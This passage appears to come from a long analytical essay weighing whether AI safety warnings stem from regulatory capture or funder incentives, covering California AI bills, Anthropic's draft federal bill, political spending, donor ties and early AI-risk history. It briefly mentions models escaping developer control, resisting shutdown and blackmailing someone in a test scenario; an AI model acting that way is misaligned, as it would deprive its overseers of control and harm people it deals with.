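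Ng's worry about open-source AI had some basis in the bill's text. A developer had to take reasonable care that copies of its model did not cause a catastrophe, including copies that other people had modified. Meta might have stopped giving its models away, which would have hurt startups that built on them. OpenAI and Google could have benefited from a weaker Meta, but both opposed the bill. The bill would also have imposed costs on the big technology companies that rent out computing power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that it imposed duties on them as well as on developers.

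SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is milder. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic facts about it and report serious safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Legislators had raised that threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to address opponents' objections, according to a California Assembly analysis (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies.

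Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". Anthropic already published most of what the law required, and it argued in its endorsement that without a law, laboratories might cut back their safety programmes to compete. SB 53 therefore served Anthropic's interests in one way, by protecting it from being undercut by OpenAI, Google and Meta. It gave Anthropic no obvious advantage over startups, which were Sacks's concern.

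The same split appeared in September 2026 over a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic backed it, but OpenAI objected and preferred a requirement closer to one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, from July 2025, also suggested its own cutoff of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or equipment, and invited startups to comment. Anthropic's fuller proposal, the Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, raised the revenue figure to $500 million. The table compares this framework with the two California bills and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that House members introduced that summer. The details of the FRONTIER Act come from *Congress moves at tech pace*.

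| Text | Developers covered | Heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100m in computing costs | Ability to shut the model down; safety protocol; yearly audit |
| SB 53 (law since 2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500m revenue | Published safety framework; risk summaries; incident reports |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Over 10²⁵ operations, and either $500m in AI revenue or $1bn a year in AI research spending | Risk report every six months; outside evaluation |
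| FRONTIER Act (introduced 2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties from $50m revenue plus $1bn in AI spending over three years; most from $5bn and $10bn | Yearly audit; for the largest, ongoing assessment by a licensed body |

Anthropic's framework is easier on mid-sized companies than the FRONTIER Act. Suppose a company trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, earns $60 million a year and has spent $400 million on AI in each of the past three years. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits, but Anthropic's framework would not cover the company.

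Open models are a harder case for Anthropic. In its framework, it asks covered developers to protect their models from theft, a duty that makes little sense for a company that gives its models away. Townhall argues that Meta has the most to fear from new rules because its open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room" for open models while addressing their specific risks. Whether such rules are fair will depend on whether they respond to dangers found in testing or restrict open release itself.

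### The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the terms. Only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators would inspect AI companies, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and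 incident reports.

Safety advocates were angry. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects their reactions. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the bill would leave people less protected against catastrophe than they are under existing law. He objected that a judge deciding whether to stop a model would have to weigh the harm to the developer, but not the harm to the public from letting it run. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. But he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and warned that without government licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit.

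Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, asked whether the draft met Anthropic's standard, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026). In June the company had said that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework. The framework had listed court approval as one option for blocking models, so including it in the draft was not a retreat. But the framework had also suggested exploring licences for evaluators and paying them from pooled or public funds, and the draft included neither idea.

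In a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had taken the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion directly from California law. That law, SB 53, does use the same numbers, but to define the risks that companies must assess and disclose. The draft used them to decide when a judge could stop a model, where a high threshold does more damage. Cimino agreed that it was "probably time" to reconsider the numbers, and promised to rewrite the section on state law. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) went too far in claiming that the government could not regulate a model below the threshold. Under the draft, companies would still have faced liability, and the government would have kept its export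 controls and other national security powers.

Sacks attacked the draft from the other side, saying that its lower threshold for frontier models could catch much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). The framework on which Anthropic based the draft does set a lower threshold for computing power, but it applies only to developers that also earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion a year on research, which very few startups do.

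The draft doesn't fit Sacks's theory well. If Anthropic were using fear to win rules so strict that only it could comply, it would be unlikely to have asked for rules that safety advocates found too weak. But the draft fits Stigler's theory quite well, because a mild federal law that replaces stricter state laws would benefit the whole industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 book on regulatory capture, use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry weakens regulation.

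A less cynical explanation for the demand for a judge could be fear of arbitrary treatment. The administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for nearly three weeks in June, and Bullock pointed out that a president hostile to one company could easily abuse a power to shut models down. That fear is still self-interested, but it is not a wish to crush competitors. It does not explain why companies should be allowed to choose and pay unlicensed evaluators.

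Amodei's five principles, published on 30 November and quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), are stricter on both points. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block training as well as release. Hot Air's columnist objects that the testers would come from a circle of organisations tied to Anthropic by money and friendship. Sacks has made the same complaint about METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that Amodei suggested as an evaluator. Jaan Tallinn, for instance, has invested in Anthropic and also funds safety groups. Legislators should ask about such ties, but the ties are a reason for strict rules on who may be an evaluator. Licensing and government testing are two ways to enforce those rules.

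### What both sides spend

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. Some of its lobbying has little to do with safety. In California it spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting policies that favour data centres.

Much larger sums have gone into elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It raised $125 million, while Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited the use of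 its donations for election work. The restriction may not matter much, since Anthropic's money can cover a group's other work and free more money from other donors for campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million to the Public First network.

AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). More than a quarter of that went to one New York primary, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Meta set aside another $65 million for its own political groups and later withdrew $25 million of it. By October, Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly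 not working.

Opponents of regulation have as much money at stake as Anthropic. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that their firm has billions of dollars invested in AI startups. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also large donors, even though OpenAI has endorsed calls to slow down. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that a non-profit linked to Leading the Future has urged Congress to override state AI laws.

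Yandle's story also fits the side that wants fewer rules. Leading the Future planned advertisements about the economy and immigration, some of which would not mention AI, and its spokesman talks about American jobs and the race with China. Many people sincerely worry about China, which gives investors who would profit from fewer rules a respectable cause.

### What would count as evidence of capture

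If Anthropic were seeking capture of the kind Sacks describes, it would push for requirements with high fixed costs, resist exemptions for small companies, and oppose penalties that grow with its size. Its published proposals mostly do the reverse. In the June framework, Anthropic exempts small developers and recommends fines that rise with a company's global revenue. It also says compliance should give a company no immunity from lawsuits, which undercuts Sacks's claim that Anthropic wants official approval to replace product liability.

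A company's private requests are better evidence than its publications, because it has less reason to consider how a private request will look. The October draft therefore counts for more than its brief news coverage suggests, and it supports the charge of corrosive capture better than anything Sacks has cited. Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts for little in its favour, since the law imposed almost no burden on it, but support for a law that made it change its own plans would count for much more.

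The charge would be much stronger if Anthropic kept trying to override state laws while resisting independent evaluators, or if it pushed for limits on open models that testing had not shown to be dangerous. It would be weaker if Anthropic backed a bill that left stricter state laws in place and let a regulator it had not chosen block the release of Claude.

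## The case that safety researchers raise alarm to fund their own field

Anthropic earns money from its customers whether or not they fear AI, but most AI safety non-profits rely on donors who worry about AI. Critics therefore accuse these groups, and academics who share their donors, of raising alarm to pay for their own work.

The AI safety field can overstate the danger without anyone lying. Suppose ten groups investigate the danger and seven conclude that it is small. Those seven will probably move on to other subjects, so donors and journalists will hear mostly from the three that stay.

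Alarm about AI and funding for AI safety have risen together. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it was making grants faster partly because many experts now expected transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. But a sensible donor would do the same if the danger were real and close, so the pattern fits both a real danger and alarm raised to attract funding.

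### The Singularity Institute in 2012

One of the most useful criticisms came from a charity evaluator that took the danger seriously. GiveWell (2010), co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, called the risks from AI enormous in a post and regretted that many people laughed them off. But it concluded that the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a small non-profit that warned about superhuman AI, was not a strong choice for donors.

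Two years later, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell still would not recommend the institute. It wanted to work out a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals fit with human ones, before anyone built a superhuman system. He put the chance of disaster from switching on such an AI above 90%, even if 100 brilliant people had checked the design and found no mistake. Complex plans, he argued, usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought programmers could build a safer "tool", which would show people options as Google Maps shows routes, instead of an "agent" that acts by itself. The institute had published almost nothing on that idea.

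His complaints about the organisation are more relevant to the charge about money. He said it had passed up chances for achievements that outsiders would find impressive, and had set few goals that donors could hold it to. Its staff published little research per person and spent much of their time on blog posts and "rationality training". In 2009 a thief took $118,803 from it, 22% of that year's budget.

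Some donors were willing to overlook all this. Supporters told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because the cause was so important. Karnofsky (2016) later recalled that most supporters he met relied mainly on this argument. A group whose donors accept it never has to show that its work is good, because a big enough possible disaster can justify funding even weak work. Karnofsky rejected the argument, and noted that the institute's most prominent figures did too. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk set their money aside until they found a better organisation.

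Karnofsky praised the institute's people for sincerely wanting to help, and he did not accuse it of exaggerating the danger to raise money. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered.

The argument about tools is much weaker now that AI companies sell agents and customers want them. Karnofsky's complaint about testing still applies to many of the organisations that safety donors support. Researchers can now run experiments on real models, and donors can ask to see the results, but it is much harder for a group that campaigns or trains people to show that it has made a difference.

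### Donors and policy staff

By 2023 critics worried more that safety money was buying influence than that it was being wasted. That October, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that this network was steering legislators to focus on speculative catastrophes and to favour licensing rules that could help leading AI companies with ties to the funder.

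Legislators know that someone is paying for a lobbyist's advice, but they can more easily mistake advice from a fellow who works alongside their staff for the office's own. Outside groups have long paid for fellows in Congress, however, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists there since the 1970s. Reporters established who paid the AI fellows but offered much less evidence that any fellow had changed a bill to suit a donor.

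Coefficient Giving is open about wanting to shape the field. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* cites as a success that over 80% of the alumni of MATS, a research training programme Coefficient supports, work full-time in AI safety and security. They make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. A donor that pays to train both the staff of AI companies and the officials who examine those companies has considerable influence, even if it never tells anyone what to think.

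In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, took the charge further. Its article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges that effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good with each donation, made a premeditated effort to use the Hugging Face break-in, the July employee letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown. The article's evidence is mostly shared donors and past employers. For example, two non-profits helped organise the letter. A leader of one had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports the other.

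Those ties are worth knowing about but are weak evidence of a plot. AI safety has so few donors that an investigator could find similar ties between almost any two groups in the field. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, so the campaigners did not have to invent an incident. The article is also careless in places. It says Jaan Tallinn leads the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but Manifund lists him as a funder and names other people as the board and chief executive of the company that runs the fund.

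Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres focus more on the donors' beliefs. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to seven overlapping movements. These include transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings with technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that their wealthy followers have funded both the attempt to build such an intelligence and research on keeping it safe.

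The history of these ideas cannot show whether the warnings are true. A researcher can test whether a model resists being shut down without holding any view on transhumanism. The claim about money is stronger, because donors who worried about AI helped launch OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Money and friendship between funders and companies

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. On its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who by then ran Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from the partnership than from the work its money would fund. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

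The disclosure was unusually frank, but it did not make the decision independent. Readers learned that the funder's head had close personal ties to the people he was funding, but they still had to take his word that the grant was a good one. The grant brought no financial return to the donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, since neither they nor their foundation own any of OpenAI, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organization became more of a business.

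Several of the people with these ties are now at Anthropic. Daniela Amodei co-founded the company with her brother, and Karnofsky, now her husband, works there. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that he led the development of the company's revised safety policy in February 2026. Joe Carlsmith led the Open Philanthropy team that investigated the beliefs behind its AI spending, such as how soon powerful AI would arrive and how bad it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. People with the same expertise often move between the same few employers, but grantmakers who may one day want a job at Anthropic have a reason not to offend it.

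Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares into a non-profit so that they would not profit personally. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Forbes later put the couple's holding at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would be worth $12 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The couple's main foundation, Good Ventures, listed assets of $10.1 billion in its latest tax filing, so the Anthropic shares could have become as important to their giving as everything else that funds it.

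It is still unclear where the shares are. Moskovitz has said they are entirely in "our foundation", but the Good Ventures filing groups its private investments together and does not name Anthropic. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not go to Coefficient. A spokesman for the couple declined to name the non-profit to the *New York Times*, whose report is quoted at length in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Until the couple name the non-profit, outsiders cannot check which safety groups it pays.

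In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass based a viral accusation on this uncertainty. He argued that frightening stories about AI raise the value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, and that the shares help to pay for METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. METR refuses money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing. The second claim is weak because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and could support METR without selling any Anthropic shares. He has also said publicly that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, which seems inconsistent with trying to raise the value of his shares. Still, a holding worth billions gives his foundation a financial interest in Anthropic's success, which is a reason for METR to publish enough detail for others to check its reviews.

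### What Anthropic's donors may do to the field

Donations from Anthropic's staff could soon far exceed Moskovitz's. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the public offering price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $5.6 billion, about three times what its main philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and much of the money will probably go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare.

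Critics worry that these donors will go easy on the company that made them rich. Anthropic's February policy calls for outside bodies with no financial interest in the company to review its safety claims. Karnofsky has acknowledged that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do these reviews. A reviewer who hopes for donations from hundreds of Anthropic staff would have a reason to write a lenient report, even if nobody at the company asked for one.

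Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, already accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer, which reports the accusation, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. A rejected applicant's word is weak evidence of a funder's motive, but Coefficient may well attract more of Anthropic's money. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of the two expected main channels for the new wealth.

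Tallinn's giving counts against the idea that Anthropic's investors always protect their investment, since his priorities as a donor include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. Anthropic's critics in the field have also kept speaking out, as the Center for AI Safety's coalition showed just before the share sale. But the donations have hardly begun, so it is too early to know what effect they will have.

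More donors will not necessarily make the field more independent. As The Next Web points out, founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all depend on the same few companies. A crash in AI stocks would hurt all these donors at once, and a rule that slowed the companies might too.

The original charge was that dependence on worried donors would lead a safety group to exaggerate the risks of AI in general. This worry is that dependence on Anthropic's staff would lead it to say too little about the risks from Anthropic. A group could have both faults, for example by warning of extinction in every report while treating Claude as the safe exception.

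### What the safeguards leave unsolved

In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it would give away the shares it gets from future investments in AI and biosecurity companies. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that Coefficient wants to be able to invest in for-profit companies because some of the most important safety work happens there. Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in total before the end of 2027.

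The policy does not apply to the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz bought in 2021, which are probably the largest conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving could also still benefit indirectly from shares donated to charities it funds. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) had already announced a $212 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation. If the charity later sells donated shares for $100 million, Coefficient could give it $100 million less than planned and spend the savings on something else. It would then gain almost as much from the shares as if it had kept them.

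So far Coefficient seems to be doing the opposite. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced $2 billion for GiveWell's expanded malaria work five weeks after the share policy. The commitment also shows that Coefficient does not need AI to be dangerous, because its staff could move the money to malaria and keep their organisation if they decided that the risk was small. A group that exists only to study AI risk could not do this, so grant recipients are under much more pressure to find danger than the largest donor is.

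The Astralis Foundation avoids the most obvious conflicts of interest by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It also refuses money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy, and Manifund reports that Astralis has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. Refusing employees' money addresses the worry about Anthropic's staff better than Coefficient's policy does, but it does not by itself exclude an outside investor such as Moskovitz. The groups that Astralis supports may still take money from AI companies. If every funder adopted the rule, the field would lose what may become its largest source of income.

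Neither safeguard can do much about friendships, marriages or hopes of a future job. They also don't address the original complaint, because a donor who owns no stock in any AI company may still prefer researchers with the same fears. Donors could reduce that problem by paying capable sceptics and promising to publish whatever they find.

The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund says it does not want to recommend grants for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety donors simply pay people to raise alarm, though a funder could also use such a rule to silence a justified warning.

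### How much funding changes results in medicine

Researchers have measured how sponsors affect medical research. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical evidence network Cochrane, covered 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 studies with other funding favoured a treatment, about 64 in every 100 industry-funded ones would.

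Industry-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. For harmful side effects, the estimate was 1.37, but the confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to show a difference in either direction.

The usual checks on study methods did not explain the gap. Industry-funded studies did about as well as other studies on most of them, and better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. Bias may enter when a company compares its drug with a weak alternative or leaves a disappointing study unpublished. Companies may also choose to test drugs that are already likely to work, which could explain part of the gap without bias.

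The closest match in AI to industry-funded medical research is a company that pays for tests of its own model. The medical evidence suggests that such tests will be too reassuring, whereas critics accuse safety researchers of exaggerating the danger. A donor who fears extinction would welcome alarming results, but Lundh and colleagues did not study such donors.

Funding could still plausibly bias safety research in a similar way. A researcher could try 50 scenarios, find one in which the model blackmails somebody, and publish only that one. The bias could even be larger than in medicine, because drug trials usually measure agreed outcomes such as deaths or blood pressure, while estimates of extinction risk depend much more on judgement. However, philanthropists who fund safety research, unlike drug companies, don't gain sales from a particular result.

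The medical figures justify giving less weight to results that please their funders, but not ignoring them, since even in medicine most of the favourable findings would probably have appeared without industry money. If a team with different funding repeats an experiment and gets the same answer, the result should be given more weight.

### Do people enter AI safety for the money?

Defenders reply that anyone who wanted to get rich from AI would build it. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion of its shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That is an average of $44 million each, or about $17 million if that figure includes the seven co-founders' shares. The typical employee has less, since those who joined early hold far more than recent recruits. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund advertises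 engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 a year, so an engineer on the top salary would need about 50 years to earn $17 million.

This is good evidence that engineers at safety non-profits could have made more money elsewhere, but poor evidence about safety researchers at Anthropic, who also receive shares. For people with technical skills, pay differs much more between non-profits and leading AI companies than between safety and capability work at the same company.

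The reply is also weaker for people who cannot build AI. A philosopher or a campaigner may have no offer from Anthropic to turn down, and a safety job may pay better than their other options. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* says that worrying about AI professionally can be "a very-well-paid career" in San Francisco, Washington or London. Coefficient's Project Tailwind offers founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and running an organisation of that size brings status and influence as well as a salary.

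Even people who gave up money to enter the field may find it hard to leave. By 35, an engineer who took a pay cut at 25 out of real concern could have a reputation, friends and a staff that all depend on AI being dangerous. The pay cut shows that the engineer was sincere at 25, but it is a poor guide to how easily the same person could accept evidence ten years later that the danger was small.

Independent AI safety groups in China have almost no money, yet a ChinaTalk writer met plenty of talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time but were expected to get a "real" job. If grants had created the concern, few people there should share it. The writer's account suggests that funding affects how many people can work on AI safety more than how many worry about it. The comparison is rough, because one writer's acquaintances are a small sample and may have picked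 up their worries from Western groups that donors support.

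## The case that the warnings are sincere and should be judged on their content

The fear that machines could escape human control is older than AI companies and AI safety grants. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Information Age quotes his conclusion that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

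Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, gave reasons that other people could test. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with programs that learned to play checkers from records of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it, who could no longer foresee its moves. Machines also work faster than people, so people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. And a machine pursues the goal in its program, which may differ from what its owner wants. Wiener imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, which bankrupts its owner with unsold stock before he learns he should have stopped it. He also imagined a machine that learns from war games and wins on points at the cost of the country's survival. Researchers would now call both examples alignment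 failures.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the step that worries people most today. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He favoured building such a machine and thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

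Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, but within a few years he decided it would be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. In 2003 Nick Bostrom described a superintelligent machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because its only goal is to make paperclips. DeepMind, the oldest of today's three best-known frontier developers, was founded later, in 2010.

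Katja Grace, a researcher who met many of the people involved, goes through the history year by year in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* (2026). In 2009 she spent a few months with people who worried about AI, and argued with them because they hadn't convinced her. There seemed to be about twenty of them in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. In 2014 most people around her thought the danger was at least a decade away, and they disagreed about whether it was futile to work on it so early. Nobody would promote a product by having that debate. Grace has since made a career in the field, so she has the interests of any grant-funded researcher, but readers can check most of the important dates without relying on her.

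This history refutes the claim that AI executives invented the danger, but not the claim that they use it. A reader of Grace's essay made this distinction in a comment, and the more careful critics, such as Kayser-Bril, claimed only that executives had noticed that the story worked. The age of the idea also doesn't make it true. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, and no one did.

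Defenders have a better reply to the claim that the technology industry uses fear to sell AI. For years, most of the industry didn't. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018, and Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. If fear sells AI, the heads of Meta, Amazon and Nvidia passed up an easy way to sell it. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. By late 2023, when he had a hugely successful product to sell, he told an interviewer that he did not think everyone would go extinct.

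The contrast is less clear now. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that in late August Microsoft and Amazon joined OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other technology companies in signing a letter calling for collective action to prepare for superintelligence. Altman has also gone back to warning about AI. So the big companies' earlier silence is evidence about how the fear began and spread, but poor evidence about why executives talk about it in 2026.

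### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Warnings that employees give without their company's approval are harder to explain as marketing. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text, images and code.

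Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He said that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first, despite the risk, because nobody else would act responsibly. He added that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press and expressed fear in private.

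International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told CNN current models could do serious damage by hacking, but posed no risk of extinction "right now" because they were not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity. He feared instead a self-improving system of the kind Good had described, which would get better faster than people could supervise it. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

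Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% (Scripps News' *Gambling with our lives* mistakenly reports his estimate as under 10%). He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks leads its work on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, and that developers carried on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they were racing less responsible rivals.

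Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects posts from nine researchers and executives, including Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic and called the worry common among her peers. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving. Nobody could make that trade with him, so his statement is weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He has told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate.

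Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic by leaving after four months, two months before he would have received his first ones, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. But he kept his shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when the political scientist Robert Reich asked him about them at Stanford in November, Coxon said that he liked money and agreed that it was "blood money". He also said that he was unsure whether he had been right to leave and that he might go back to an AI company.

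His OpenAI shares weaken his claim to the moral high ground, but it's not obvious which way they would bias him. He profits from his warnings if they raise the value of AI companies, as critics believe, but he probably loses money if they lead to the ban he suggested. If he were dishonest, he could also have given Reich a more flattering answer.

His accusation is narrower than "gambling with our lives" suggests. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would under pressure. He was accusing the company of joining the race, which it does openly, and not of a hidden lapse. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the whistleblower label for the same reason, since in his view he was only repeating in public what researchers discuss in private.

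Coxon denies that his resignation was part of a coordinated campaign. He says he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, and they quickly spread his posts. Campaigners helped make him famous, but that does not show that they caused his resignation.

Anthropic also did not behave as if it welcomed the publicity. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but when CNN asked the company for comment, it pointed to a follow-up post in which Hubinger said present models posed little danger. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the episode could complicate the share sale. The sale went ahead and broke records, but nobody at Anthropic could have been sure in September that it would.

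### What the sceptics accepted

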